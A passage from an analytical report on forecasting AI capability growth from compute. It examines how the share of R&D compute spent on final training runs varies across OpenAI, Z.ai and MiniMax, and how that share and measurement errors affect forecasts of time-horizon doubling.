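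OpenAI's 9.6% implies a multiplier of about 10, far above that limit. One possible explanation is that compute for experiments has grown much faster than compute for final runs. If the training share fell from 45% in 2021 to 10% in 2024, and training compute grew fourfold a year, then total R&D compute grew about 6.6-fold a year, and the assumption that the two grow in proportion was badly wrong.

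But much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate includes. Cottier and colleagues set out to estimate the compute used to develop a particular model. OpenAI's $5 billion covers all the company's work on improving its models, including basic research and large models it abandoned. A project such as BLOOM has one goal and ends when the model is finished, so it has less of this other work to count. Measuring a trend would require company-wide figures from several years, but the published estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax cover only about one year each.

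Whitfill and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their main forecast uses only growth rates. One variant of their model, in which extra training compute becomes less valuable as runs get larger, also requires the level of compute. For that variant, they assume that training compute is always one-tenth of the total, based on Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. This applies a 2024 figure to years as early as 2018, when OpenAI was a research non-profit with no commercial product.

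### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The best evidence that the share can change quickly comes from OpenAI in 2025. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meanwhile, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The reason was that developers changed how they trained their models. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers introduced new methods of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute then improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it required far less additional compute because post-training had used so little to begin with.

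In an illustration from Epoch AI, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would achieve the same performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. The $200 million is also only illustrative, since Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent training Grok 4.

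OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. Each post-training experiment needs more time and compute on a larger model, and good post-training data take time to design and collect. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, partly because Anthropic's models had been better at coding. A smaller model is cheaper to serve, too, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

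The new methods reduced the training share because OpenAI needed less compute for the final run and more experiments to work out how to do the post-training. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5.

How far the share fell depends on OpenAI's other releases. To keep it at 9.6% of $9 billion, OpenAI would have had to spend about $860 million on final runs. If GPT-5 cost less than the $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5, all the other models together would have had to cost at least $470 million, about five times as much as in the previous year, which is possible but seems unlikely. If OpenAI spent the same amount on final runs as before, the share fell to about 5%.

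Training compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but OpenAI's R&D spending nearly doubled. An outsider who looked only at flagship models and assumed that experimental compute is proportional to training compute would have wrongly inferred that OpenAI's experimental compute fell too.

### Will training compute catch up?

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute would double the compute used for the whole run, so developers would have to make their training runs larger again to keep improving their models. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of pre-training data or of tasks for reinforcement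 learning. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, so a good estimate of its training compute would test this prediction.

Even if the prediction is right, the training share may not recover, because it rises only if training compute grows faster than total R&D compute, which has also been growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, a 9.6% share would mean $2.4 billion for final runs, enough for six models that each cost as much as GPT-4.5.

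A company also can't devote most of its chips to one run for long. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You considers a 10²⁷ FLOP run at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs. The run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. Josh You calls this "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed its chips for customers and experiments.

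By one estimate, serving customers took 44% of OpenAI's compute. That would have left 280,000 GPUs for R&D, and the run would have occupied at least 71% of them. But it would have lasted only a quarter of the year, so it would have used about 18% of the year's R&D chip time if the number of chips stayed the same. This helps explain why a final run can be very large and still account for a small share of R&D compute.

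### The largest, the best and the flagship

Whether the training share has been stable also depends on which runs a forecaster follows. Epoch AI's growth rates for training compute differ widely because they cover different sets of models.

| Models followed | Period | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at each date | Since 2018 | 4.2-fold a year |
| Leading language models | Since 2020 | About 5-fold a year (90% interval 4 to 6) |
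| Most models with state-of-the-art performance | March 2023 to September 2025 | Less than 1.6-fold a year |
| OpenAI's flagship | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Very likely fell |

The rate for state-of-the-art models comes from comparing their training compute with GPT-4's. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown 5-fold a year, it would have increased 56-fold over that period.

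The gap arose because the models trained with the most compute were no longer always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly outperform the leading models from other companies. In earlier years the choice of model mattered less. OpenAI increased training compute around 100-fold from each numbered GPT model to the next. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, that was about 5-fold a year, the same growth rate as for the largest runs by any developer.

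The growth rate for the largest runs may also have slowed. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the earlier trend had continued, someone would have trained a model with five times as much compute by then. A company may have done so without disclosing it, since the most secretive companies are also among those with the most compute.

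Which of these rates to use depends on the purpose. A forecaster calculating a company's training share needs the total compute of all its final runs. A forecaster using Y = F(AC) to predict the time horizon of the best models needs the training compute of those models. The record for the largest run by any developer fits neither purpose well, because a new company can set it by spending heavily on a single model, as xAI did with Grok 4, even if nobody else's training share has changed.

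Whether the training share appears to rise or fall depends on whether one tracks the largest training runs or the best models. OpenAI's R&D compute grew roughly 2.1- to 2.9-fold in 2025, depending on whether the estimate starts from its spending or its chips. Its training share would have risen sharply if its training compute had grown 5-fold, like that of the largest runs, but would have fallen by between a quarter and a half if it had grown 1.6-fold, like that of the best models.

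### Companies behind the frontier

The training share might also depend on how advanced a company is. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas at scale to discover which ones work. A follower can avoid much of this experimentation by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how rivals' models behave or training on text those models generated. Sometimes knowing that a rival has succeeded is enough, because researchers can then concentrate on the same problem. If followers do need fewer experiments, their training shares should be higher.

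MiniMax fits this idea. Its share is the highest of the three, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. Z.ai fits less well, since its share is close to OpenAI's although it too is behind the frontier. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. This is weak evidence that Z.ai also learned from Claude, because the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

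Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to decide the matter. The margins of error are also as large as the differences between companies. The interval for MiniMax without Hailuo, 6.4% to 23.5%, includes the estimates for all three. Z.ai and MiniMax are both followers with similar R&D budgets, yet one estimate is nearly twice the other. Something besides distance from the frontier, such as MiniMax's video business or errors in the data, must explain that difference.

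The open projects also don't settle whether following other developers raises the share of compute spent on final training. Hugging Face started the project that produced BLOOM to build an open version of GPT-3, so BLOOM's developers were following a proven example, but they still used most of their compute on work other than the final training run. The OLMo developers were also well behind the frontier and had a much higher training share, but they had already built earlier versions of the same model. Experience with one's own previous models may save as many experiments as learning from a competitor.

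Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data. Anthropic's filing has been of limited help because it doesn't divide compute costs between training and other uses. Anthropic also doesn't disclose the size of its models, so outsiders can't estimate the cost of its final runs as they did for Z.ai and MiniMax.

If followers do need fewer experiments, the share should also change within a single company. A developer that catches up with the leaders can no longer copy them, so its compute for experiments would grow faster than its compute for final runs. Proportionality would then hold best for companies that stay about the same distance from the frontier, and forecasters should be especially careful about assuming it for a company that has recently caught up.

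## Which measure errs less when the share changes?

OpenAI's training share probably fell in 2025, so forecasters can't assume that training and experimental compute always grow at the same rate. When the two growth rates differ, a forecast based on only one measure can be wrong even if the data are perfect. Total R&D compute gives a smaller error than training compute only if experiments improve algorithms strongly enough. At a training share of 10%, r would have to exceed about 0.82, and published estimates fall both above and below that value.

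### The error of each measure

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon grows in proportion to:

g_C + r·g_E

Here g_C and g_E are the growth rates of training and experimental compute, and r is the long-run return to research. A forecaster with only one measure has to use its growth rate for both g_C and g_E, so the prediction is (1 + r) times that rate. The error is the true value minus the prediction.

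| Measure used | Prediction | Error (true minus predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | (1 + r)·g_C | −r × (g_C − g_E) |
| Experimental compute | (1 + r)·g_E | 1 × (g_C − g_E) |
| Total R&D compute | (1 + r)·g_(E+C) | (s_E − r·s_C) × (g_C − g_E) |

Whitfill and colleagues derive only the error for total R&D compute, in an appendix. The other two errors and the comparisons based on them are this report's own calculations from their equations.

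If training compute grows faster than experimental compute, a forecaster who uses training compute will predict too much progress, because experiments grew more slowly than the forecast assumes. A forecaster who uses experimental compute will predict too little. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by their shares of R&D compute. Its error is therefore the same weighted average of the other two errors:

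s_C × (−r) + s_E × 1 = s_E − r·s_C

Those errors have opposite signs, so they partly cancel, and the total is never the worst of the three measures. They cancel completely when s_C = 1/(1 + r), which is 51% if r is 0.95. At a share of 10%, nearly all R&D compute is experimental, so the total is almost as inaccurate as experimental compute alone.

### An example with perfect data

Suppose Larkfield's training share is 10% and r is 0.95. Its training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year and its experimental compute 3-fold, so g_C is 1.50 and g_E is 1.10. The true value of g_C + r·g_E is therefore 2.55. The last column shows the growth in the time horizon that each value implies, using Whitfill and colleagues' horizon elasticity of 0.454.

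| Measure used | Value | Error | Horizon growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both growth rates (true value) | 2.55 | none | 3.2-fold |
| Training compute | 2.93 | 15% too high | 3.8-fold |
| Total R&D compute | 2.22 | 13% too low | 2.7-fold |
| Experimental compute | 2.14 | 16% too low | 2.6-fold |

The total is only slightly better than training compute here. Averaging their two predictions gives 2.58, which is 1% too high, but the average is this accurate only because r is close to 1 and the share is small. A forecaster who knew both growth rates and the training share could calculate g_E without the proportionality assumption.

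At these growth rates, Larkfield's training share would also change, reaching 14% after one year, 20% after two and 27% after three. Over the first two years, the error from using the total would shrink from 0.81 to 0.61 times the difference in growth rates, while the error from using training compute would stay at 0.95 times. If the share fell to 5% instead, the error from using the total would rise to 0.90 times the difference, and the two errors would be nearly equal.

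Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast multiplies past horizon growth by the ratio of future to past compute growth, so unequal growth rates don't always cause an error. If g_C and g_E both fell by half, the growth rate of every measure would also fall by half, and the forecast would be right whichever measure they used.

The forecast goes wrong when the two growth rates change by different proportions. Suppose Larkfield's training and experimental compute both slow to 2-fold growth a year. The horizon should then grow at 53% of its old rate. A forecaster using training compute would predict 46%, and one using total compute 61%. If the horizon had been doubling every 207 days, its doubling time should rise to about 390 days, but the forecast would be about 450 days using training compute and about 340 using the total. Using training compute exaggerates the slowdown because it overstates the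 past growth that mattered for capability.

### The break-even value of r

The total gives a smaller error than training compute when s_E − r·s_C is smaller in size than r. For shares below 1/(1 + r), this means:

1 − s_C − r·s_C < r

Rearranging gives the condition for the training share:

s_C > (1 − r)/(1 + r)

At higher shares, total R&D compute always errs less, so the same condition covers every case. The condition doesn't depend on which kind of compute grows faster or by how much.

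A forecaster who knows the share can solve the condition for the r at which the two measures are equally accurate. That value is 0.90 at a share of 5%, 0.82 at 10%, 0.67 at 20% and 0.54 at 30%. If r is 1 or more, total R&D compute is more accurate at any share.

This makes sense because r measures how much experiments matter. If r were zero, experiments would contribute nothing, and training compute would be the only input worth measuring. As r rises, a forecaster who leaves out experimental compute misses more of what drives progress. Whitfill and colleagues' suspicion that total R&D compute is the more accurate measure therefore depends on r, apart from any question of data quality.

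### OpenAI's r and the role of hiring

The value of 0.95 comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort at OpenAI. They estimated growth rates of 1.1 for algorithms (3-fold a year), 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold) and 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold). Giving compute a weight of 0.67, they calculated:

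r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

This is the return to compute and staff together, but the error formulas need the return to experimental compute alone. That depends on what happens to hiring:

- If hiring speeds up and slows down with compute, all of the research effort moves with compute, and the return is 1.1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.85. This is just above the break-even value of 0.82, so the total is slightly better.
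- If hiring follows its own course, only compute's part of the research effort responds, and the return is 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64. Training compute is then better. Its error is 0.64 times the difference in growth rates, compared with 0.84 times for the total.

Whitfill and colleagues' main model corresponds to the case where hiring follows compute, while the extension in their appendix on human labour lets hiring continue independently of compute. The suspicion in their other appendix therefore holds under the main model but fails under the human labour extension.

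The weight of compute is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's lowest figure, 59%, compares $700 million of OpenAI salaries with $1 billion of research compute in 2024. But OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $5 billion that year, and only about $0.5 billion of that went to final training runs. Counting the other $4.5 billion as experimental compute would raise the weight of compute to about 87%. The return to experimental compute would then be about 0.77 with independent hiring, which still narrowly favours training compute.

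Adding up weighted growth rates also assumes that labour can partly replace compute. Ho and Whitfill report that Whitfill and Wu's results on this reverse depending on how large experiments must be. Labour and compute are substitutes if small experiments are informative enough, but strong complements if researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest training runs. In the second case, enlarging the training runs would increase the compute needed for each useful experiment, which g_C + r·g_E leaves out.

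### How fast algorithms improve

Disagreement about the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the treatment of hiring. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. If we keep Ho and Whitfill's figures for compute, staff and the weight of compute, each rate of algorithmic progress implies a different return to experimental compute.

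| Algorithmic progress per year | Return if hiring follows compute | Return if hiring is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training at small scale) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training at the largest scale) | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 3-fold (Ho and Whitfill's assumption) | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3.5-fold (including post-training) | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 10-fold (including post-training) | 1.77 | 1.34 |

At a training share of 10%, total R&D compute errs less in both columns only with the tenfold estimate. With the two lowest estimates, from Gundlach and colleagues, training compute errs less in both. With the other two, which measure errs less depends on hiring.

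The 3.5-fold estimate fits this purpose best because Whitfill and colleagues calculated it from time horizons, which both pre-training and post-training lengthen. But its 95% interval is so wide that, even if hiring follows compute, the return could be anywhere from 0.51 to 2.8.

The tenfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Epoch AI argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting this would raise r. It also warns that those analyses ignored innovations that help more at larger scale, and that crediting the gains from these innovations to experiments alone makes r too high.

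Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training compute and research effort grew together in the past, so their effects are hard to separate, and that r would be lower if compute stopped growing so quickly. This is a particular problem for forecasting what happens when compute growth slows. But they also note that most estimates of r omit post-training and better tools for models, which would make the true value higher.

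Another concern is that existing estimates measure how efficiently developers use training compute, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. This matters less for the time horizon equation, where training efficiency is the right measure because A multiplies training compute.

### Estimates from other research fields

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates r for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program, for which the estimate is 0.825, almost exactly the break-even value at a 10% share. The estimate is significantly above 0 but not significantly below 1, so even these data don't show which compute measure is better.

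For the other fields, the intervals are very wide:

| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency of learning from data) | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic problems) | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 0.25–3.10 |

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses r = 1.25, based on the same research. These estimates are for research effort as a whole. If hiring is independent and compute has a weight of 0.67, r must exceed about 1.22 for total R&D compute to err less at a 10% share, so even 1.25 is barely enough.

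Ho and Whitfill applied a similar statistical method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21). Multiplying 1.9 by compute's weight gives about 1.3, which would favour total R&D compute even with independent hiring.

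The paper counts are not fully reliable because they miss ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a computer vision technique that language models now use. In addition, the data on software quality are only average growth rates, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress.

The individual exponents behind r also look implausible. Chan and colleagues average them across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With that λ, doubling research effort would make algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic but hope that the ratio of the two exponents is still informative.

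But their simpler calculation for OpenAI may overestimate r. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that dividing one growth rate by another probably overestimates r substantially for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill's 0.95 and Cunningham and colleagues' value of about 1 both come from this method. If the same bias applies to them, the case for using total R&D compute is weaker than they suggest.

Tadepalli's newer estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It covers the return from running AI models more efficiently so that they can do more research. His model deliberately leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show how much experiments contribute, but it relies on the same uncertain measurements of algorithmic progress. In his simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining, more than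 all the other inputs together. Better data on that rate would also help forecasters choose between compute measures.

### Could the error be small anyway?

According to Whitfill and colleagues, the total has no error if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, or if s_E equals r·s_C. They consider both conditions plausible.

The condition on shares is implausible when the training share is near 10%. With s_C at 0.1 and s_E at 0.9, the condition requires r to be 9. If OpenAI's experimental compute grew 3.7-fold a year, an r of 9 would mean its algorithms became more than 100,000 times as efficient every year. Whitfill and colleagues assume a 10% share in one variant of their forecast, so the condition conflicts with another part of their paper.

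In theory, a company that divides its compute to get as much effective compute as possible will keep moving compute from training to experiments until the last unit is equally useful in both, which happens when s_E = r·s_C. From there, moving a little more in either direction makes almost no difference, so a forecaster needs only the total. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly follow from their model.

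If OpenAI had divided its compute this way and r were 0.95, final training runs would have taken about half of its R&D compute. They actually accounted for about a tenth of its R&D spending in 2024. The low share could mean that OpenAI believes experiments are far more valuable than an r of 0.95 implies. Cunningham and colleagues similarly treat the share a company spends on an input as evidence of how important the company thinks it is. But OpenAI's experimental compute also includes abandoned models and basic research, which the company may have valued for reasons other than their effect on training efficiency.

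The remaining case, equal growth, is more plausible over long periods than short ones. Suppose Larkfield's R&D compute grew fourfold a year for seven years, or more than 16,000-fold in total, while its training share fell from 45% to 10%. With r at 0.95, a forecaster using total R&D compute would overestimate the combined effect of training and experiments by 6%, while one using training compute would underestimate it by 11%. Even a large change in the share causes a modest error when total compute has grown this much.

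Suppose that Larkfield's R&D compute grows 2.5-fold in a single year while its training share falls from 10% to 5%. Training compute grows only 1.25-fold, but experimental compute grows 2.6-fold. A forecaster using the total would overestimate their combined effect by 56%, and one using training compute would underestimate it by 62%. Whitfill and colleagues' past ratio comes from a 2018 to 2025 series, so it is closer to the seven-year case. A forecaster who used only OpenAI's growth in 2025 could make an error closer to that of the one-year case with either measure.

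## How do data errors move the forecast dates?

An error in the compute data moves the forecast dates only if it changes the ratio of past to future compute growth. The forecasting rule shows this most clearly as a doubling time:

future doubling time = past doubling time × past compute growth ÷ future compute growth

Growth here means g, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of compute. If forecasters overestimate past growth, their doubling time is too long and they date every milestone too late. Overestimating future growth makes the dates too early.

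METR found that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate in Whitfill and colleagues' data, so we can use 3.3-fold for both. If compute growth now slows to 2-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 12. Ten doublings, which would raise o3's horizon from 110 minutes to about 11 working months, would then take 10 years instead of just under 6.

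### Errors that cancel

If every estimate in the past series is three times too high, the forecast dates don't change, because compute still grows at the same rate. The future series can be wrong by a different constant factor without changing the dates, because the rule uses only its growth. In their chart of OpenAI's compute, for example, Whitfill and colleagues start the two projections from slightly different levels, one from the fitted trend line and the other from the last data point, and note that this doesn't matter for the forecast.

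Whether a forecast uses training compute or total R&D compute, its dates don't move if the forecaster gets utilisation or the price of a chip-hour wrong by the same factor every year.

Errors in growth can cancel too, but only if they change past and future growth by the same proportion. Compute inferred from benchmark scores could in principle contain such an error, because it can end up tracking effective compute, which grows 1 + r times as fast as compute itself in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If past and future growth were both overstated by a factor of 1 + r, their ratio would still be correct. But nobody has benchmark scores for future models, so forecasters take future growth from spending plans, and the error doesn't cancel. This problem affects only the training-compute route. With r at 0.95, the predicted doubling time would be 23 months instead of 12.

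An error that changes measured growth by the same factor every year doesn't cancel completely. Suppose Larkfield's compute grew 4.4-fold a year in the past and will grow 2.2-fold a year in future, and that improving utilisation contributes a factor of 1.1 to both rates. A forecaster who ignores the improvement measures 4-fold and 2-fold growth. The predicted doubling time is then 14.0 months instead of 13.2, so the forecast date for a milestone ten doublings away is about eight months too late.

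### Errors at one end of a series

If a forecaster calculates growth from only the first and last figures, an error in either one changes g by the logarithm of the error factor, divided by the number of years. The table uses the bounds for Epoch AI's three confidence grades, a period of seven years and the same slowdown to 2-fold growth.

| Error at one end | Shift in g | Doubling time if past growth looks too fast | Doubling time if past growth looks too slow |
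|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 3 times (Confident) | 0.16 | 13.6 months | 10.4 months |
| 10 times (Likely) | 0.33 | 15.3 months | 8.7 months |
| 31 times (Speculative) | 0.49 | 17.0 months | 7.0 months |

A 31-fold error shifts the forecast date of a milestone ten doublings away by about four years in either direction. If the error makes past growth look too slow, the forecaster would conclude that compute had been doubling only once a year all along, and would predict no slowdown in the horizon's growth.

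Even the smallest of these errors changes estimated past growth by 13%. The horizon's growth may be more certain. When METR left out its shortest tasks, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

Fitting a line through all the figures reduces the effect of an error in the last one. With one figure a year for eight years, such an error shifts the slope by 0.09, 0.19 or 0.29, a bit over half as much as in the table.

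Estimates of R&D compute usually have smaller errors at the start and end of the period. OpenAI's $5 billion could correspond to between 1.8 and 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on prices and utilisation, which is a factor of about 1.8 either side of the middle. Over seven years, an error of that size would lengthen the doubling time from 12.0 to 12.9 months, though some of it would probably affect both ends and cancel out.

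But most companies' R&D figures cover only a year or two. Over a single year, a 20% error in one figure changes g by 0.18, slightly more than a factor-of-3 error does over seven years.

Anthropic's stock market filing gives a firmer pair of figures. When Tom's Hardware estimated the cost of compute for training, research and internal use, the least certain part was the cost of free access to Claude. Setting that cost to zero would barely change growth from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, raising it from 4.9-fold to 5.0-fold. Anthropic's undisclosed rule for dividing its costs could still affect it.

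### Choosing models and years

Forecasters who use training compute must also choose which models to follow, and that choice can change the dates more than an error in any one estimate. Whitfill and colleagues name a 2024 article by Epoch AI as the alternative source for their compute data. Its summary figure is 4- to 5-fold growth a year, but the article contains several rates. Each would give a different doubling time if growth slowed to 2-fold.

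| Models | Past growth (90% interval) | Doubling time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at each date, since 2018, with AlphaGo | 3.3-fold (2.8 to 4.1) | 12 months (10 to 14) |
| The same, without AlphaGo | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) | 14 months (13 to 16) |
| OpenAI's top models, August 2017 to May 2024 | 5-fold (3 to 10) | 16 months (11 to 23) |
| Notable models, February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4-fold (1.5 to 11.8) | 15 months (4 to 25) |

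The whole difference between the first two rows comes from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind programs that played the board game Go. They used most of their training compute to simulate games. Both used so much compute for their time that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI leaves them out as atypical of modern machine learning. This is reasonable, but it moves the forecast date for a milestone ten doublings away by two years.

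The last row shows how little a forecaster can learn from a short period. If compute had really grown only 1.5-fold a year, 2-fold growth would be an acceleration, and the horizon would double every four months.

A company's total R&D compute covers every model it worked on, so a forecaster who uses the total doesn't have to choose among models. The forecaster still has to choose a company, and few companies have a long series of totals.

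### Past and future on different measures

Outsiders have estimates of past training compute for many models, but companies describe their plans in dollars or gigawatts. A forecaster can easily take past growth from training estimates and future growth from planned company spending.

Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, R&D compute grew 3.3-fold, and a company's plans imply that its R&D compute will double each year. The predicted doubling time is 15 months if the forecast uses training compute for past growth, and 12 months if it uses R&D compute. Over ten doublings, mixing the two measures delays the forecast by about two and a half years.

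Using training compute for past growth and total compute for future growth can make a slowdown appear where there isn't one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who used the first figure for the past and the second for the future would predict a doubling time of about 9 months instead of 5, even if both trends continued unchanged.

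Training estimates are more prone to this mismatch because companies rarely say how large their future training runs will be. A forecaster who starts from spending can at least compare a company's past and planned spending.

The R&D measure has a related weakness, since plans for total compute include the chips that will serve customers. Suppose a company's total compute doubles every year, but R&D's share of it falls from half to a quarter over four years. R&D compute then grows only 1.7-fold a year. If R&D compute grew 3.3-fold a year in the past, the horizon's doubling time should be 16 months, but a forecaster who used total compute growth would predict 12 months.

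### Changes in company plans

Plans can also change quickly, which affects the forecast whether past growth is measured by training compute or total R&D compute. OpenAI raised the compute projection it gave investors by more than 40% between February and July 2026, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says the July projection runs to the end of 2030.

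Suppose the totals of $600 billion and $856 billion both cover 2026 to 2030, and OpenAI's spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a steady rate. Spending would have to grow 1.45-fold a year to reach the lower total and 1.64-fold a year to reach the higher one. To convert these rates into growth in FLOP, a forecaster also has to assume how much more computation a dollar will buy each year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, compared with a historical rate of 30%.

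| Spending, 2026–2030 | Doubling time if performance per dollar grows 30% a year | Doubling time if it grows 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 13.1 months | 10.8 months |
| $856 billion | 10.9 months | 9.3 months |

At 49%, a milestone ten doublings away arrives about 15 months earlier with the extra $256 billion. The choice between the two price trends matters at least as much, so an error in the price trend that Whitfill and colleagues assume would affect their forecast even if OpenAI spent exactly what it planned.

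### Random errors in a fitted slope

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, plots METR's horizons directly against Epoch AI's training compute estimates. The fitted line has a slope of 0.694 on logarithmic axes, so ten times the compute goes with a horizon about five times as long. Fitting only the four GPT models with available data gives a slope of 0.509.

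Random errors in the compute estimates make the slope of time horizon against compute too shallow. Suppose ten models each used 10²⁵ FLOP and have a two-hour horizon, but their compute estimates range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. On the graph they form a horizontal row, as if extra compute made no difference. Every level of compute has a row like this, and together the rows flatten the line. Random errors in the horizons don't flatten the line, because they move points up and down and cancel on average.

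Medical researchers have the same problem with measurements such as blood pressure. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide for them, gives the fraction of the true slope that remains:

slope retained = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Statisticians call this fraction the reliability ratio, and *Regression dilution bias* describes ways to correct for it. The next table shows the ratio for Epoch AI's confidence grades. The calculation assumes that true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, about that of an even spread over three and a half orders of magnitude. It also assumes that the errors are normally distributed, so their standard deviation is the 90% bound divided by 1.645.

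| Grade | Standard deviation of error (orders of magnitude) | Slope retained | What a true slope of 0.454 would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 92% | 0.42 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 73% | 0.33 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 55% | 0.25 |

The flattening is much worse for models of similar size. If true compute covered only one order of magnitude, the fitted slope would be about 50%, 18% or 9% of the true slope. A graph of only recent leading models could therefore show almost no relationship between compute and horizon, even if the true relationship were strong.

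If the slope is too shallow, the forecast dates are too late. If the forum post's compute estimates typically had errors of the Likely size, and true compute had the spread assumed in the table, correcting for those errors would raise the slope from 0.694 to 0.95. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a 1,000-fold longer horizon would then take 4.8 years instead of 6.6. Even the corrected slope wouldn't measure the effect of compute alone. As the post acknowledges, algorithms improved as compute grew, which makes the slope steeper than it would be with algorithms fixed.

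These percentages assume the errors are independent of the true values, which isn't always the case. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* discusses a study of radon in which people without their own measurements were assigned their area's average. Such errors don't flatten the slope if the averages are accurate. Epoch AI does something similar when it assigns a model the typical utilisation for its period, so the true loss for Confident estimates may be less than 8%.

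Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast doesn't have this problem because it compares two growth rates. Each rate is the slope of a trend over time, and release dates are known exactly. Random errors in compute make such a trend less certain but don't flatten it.

Their test on Llama and Qwen does plot the horizon against compute, but it largely avoids the problem in two ways:

- Meta and Alibaba published the models' parameters and training tokens, so the compute estimates are much better than the bounds for a Confident grade suggest. If each Llama estimate were independently off by around 30%, the slope within that family would still keep about 97% of its true value.
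- The separate starting levels absorb errors that a whole family shares. If the estimates for all Qwen models were twice too high, the slope would stay the same.

Errors that vary with a model's size could still change the line's slope. For instance, the standard formula overstates compute for very small models, which makes the range of compute look too narrow and the slope slightly too steep.

Data errors would flatten a graph of the horizon against R&D compute less than they would flatten one based on poorly documented training runs. If R&D compute grew 3.3-fold a year and each of eight yearly figures had an independent error of up to a factor of 1.8, the slope would keep about 98% of its true value. But with so few points, one unusual year could change the slope a lot.

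### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Nobody can observe the algorithmic multiplier, A, directly, so Whitfill and colleagues calculate its growth from what compute leaves unexplained:

g_A = g_Y ÷ γ − g_C

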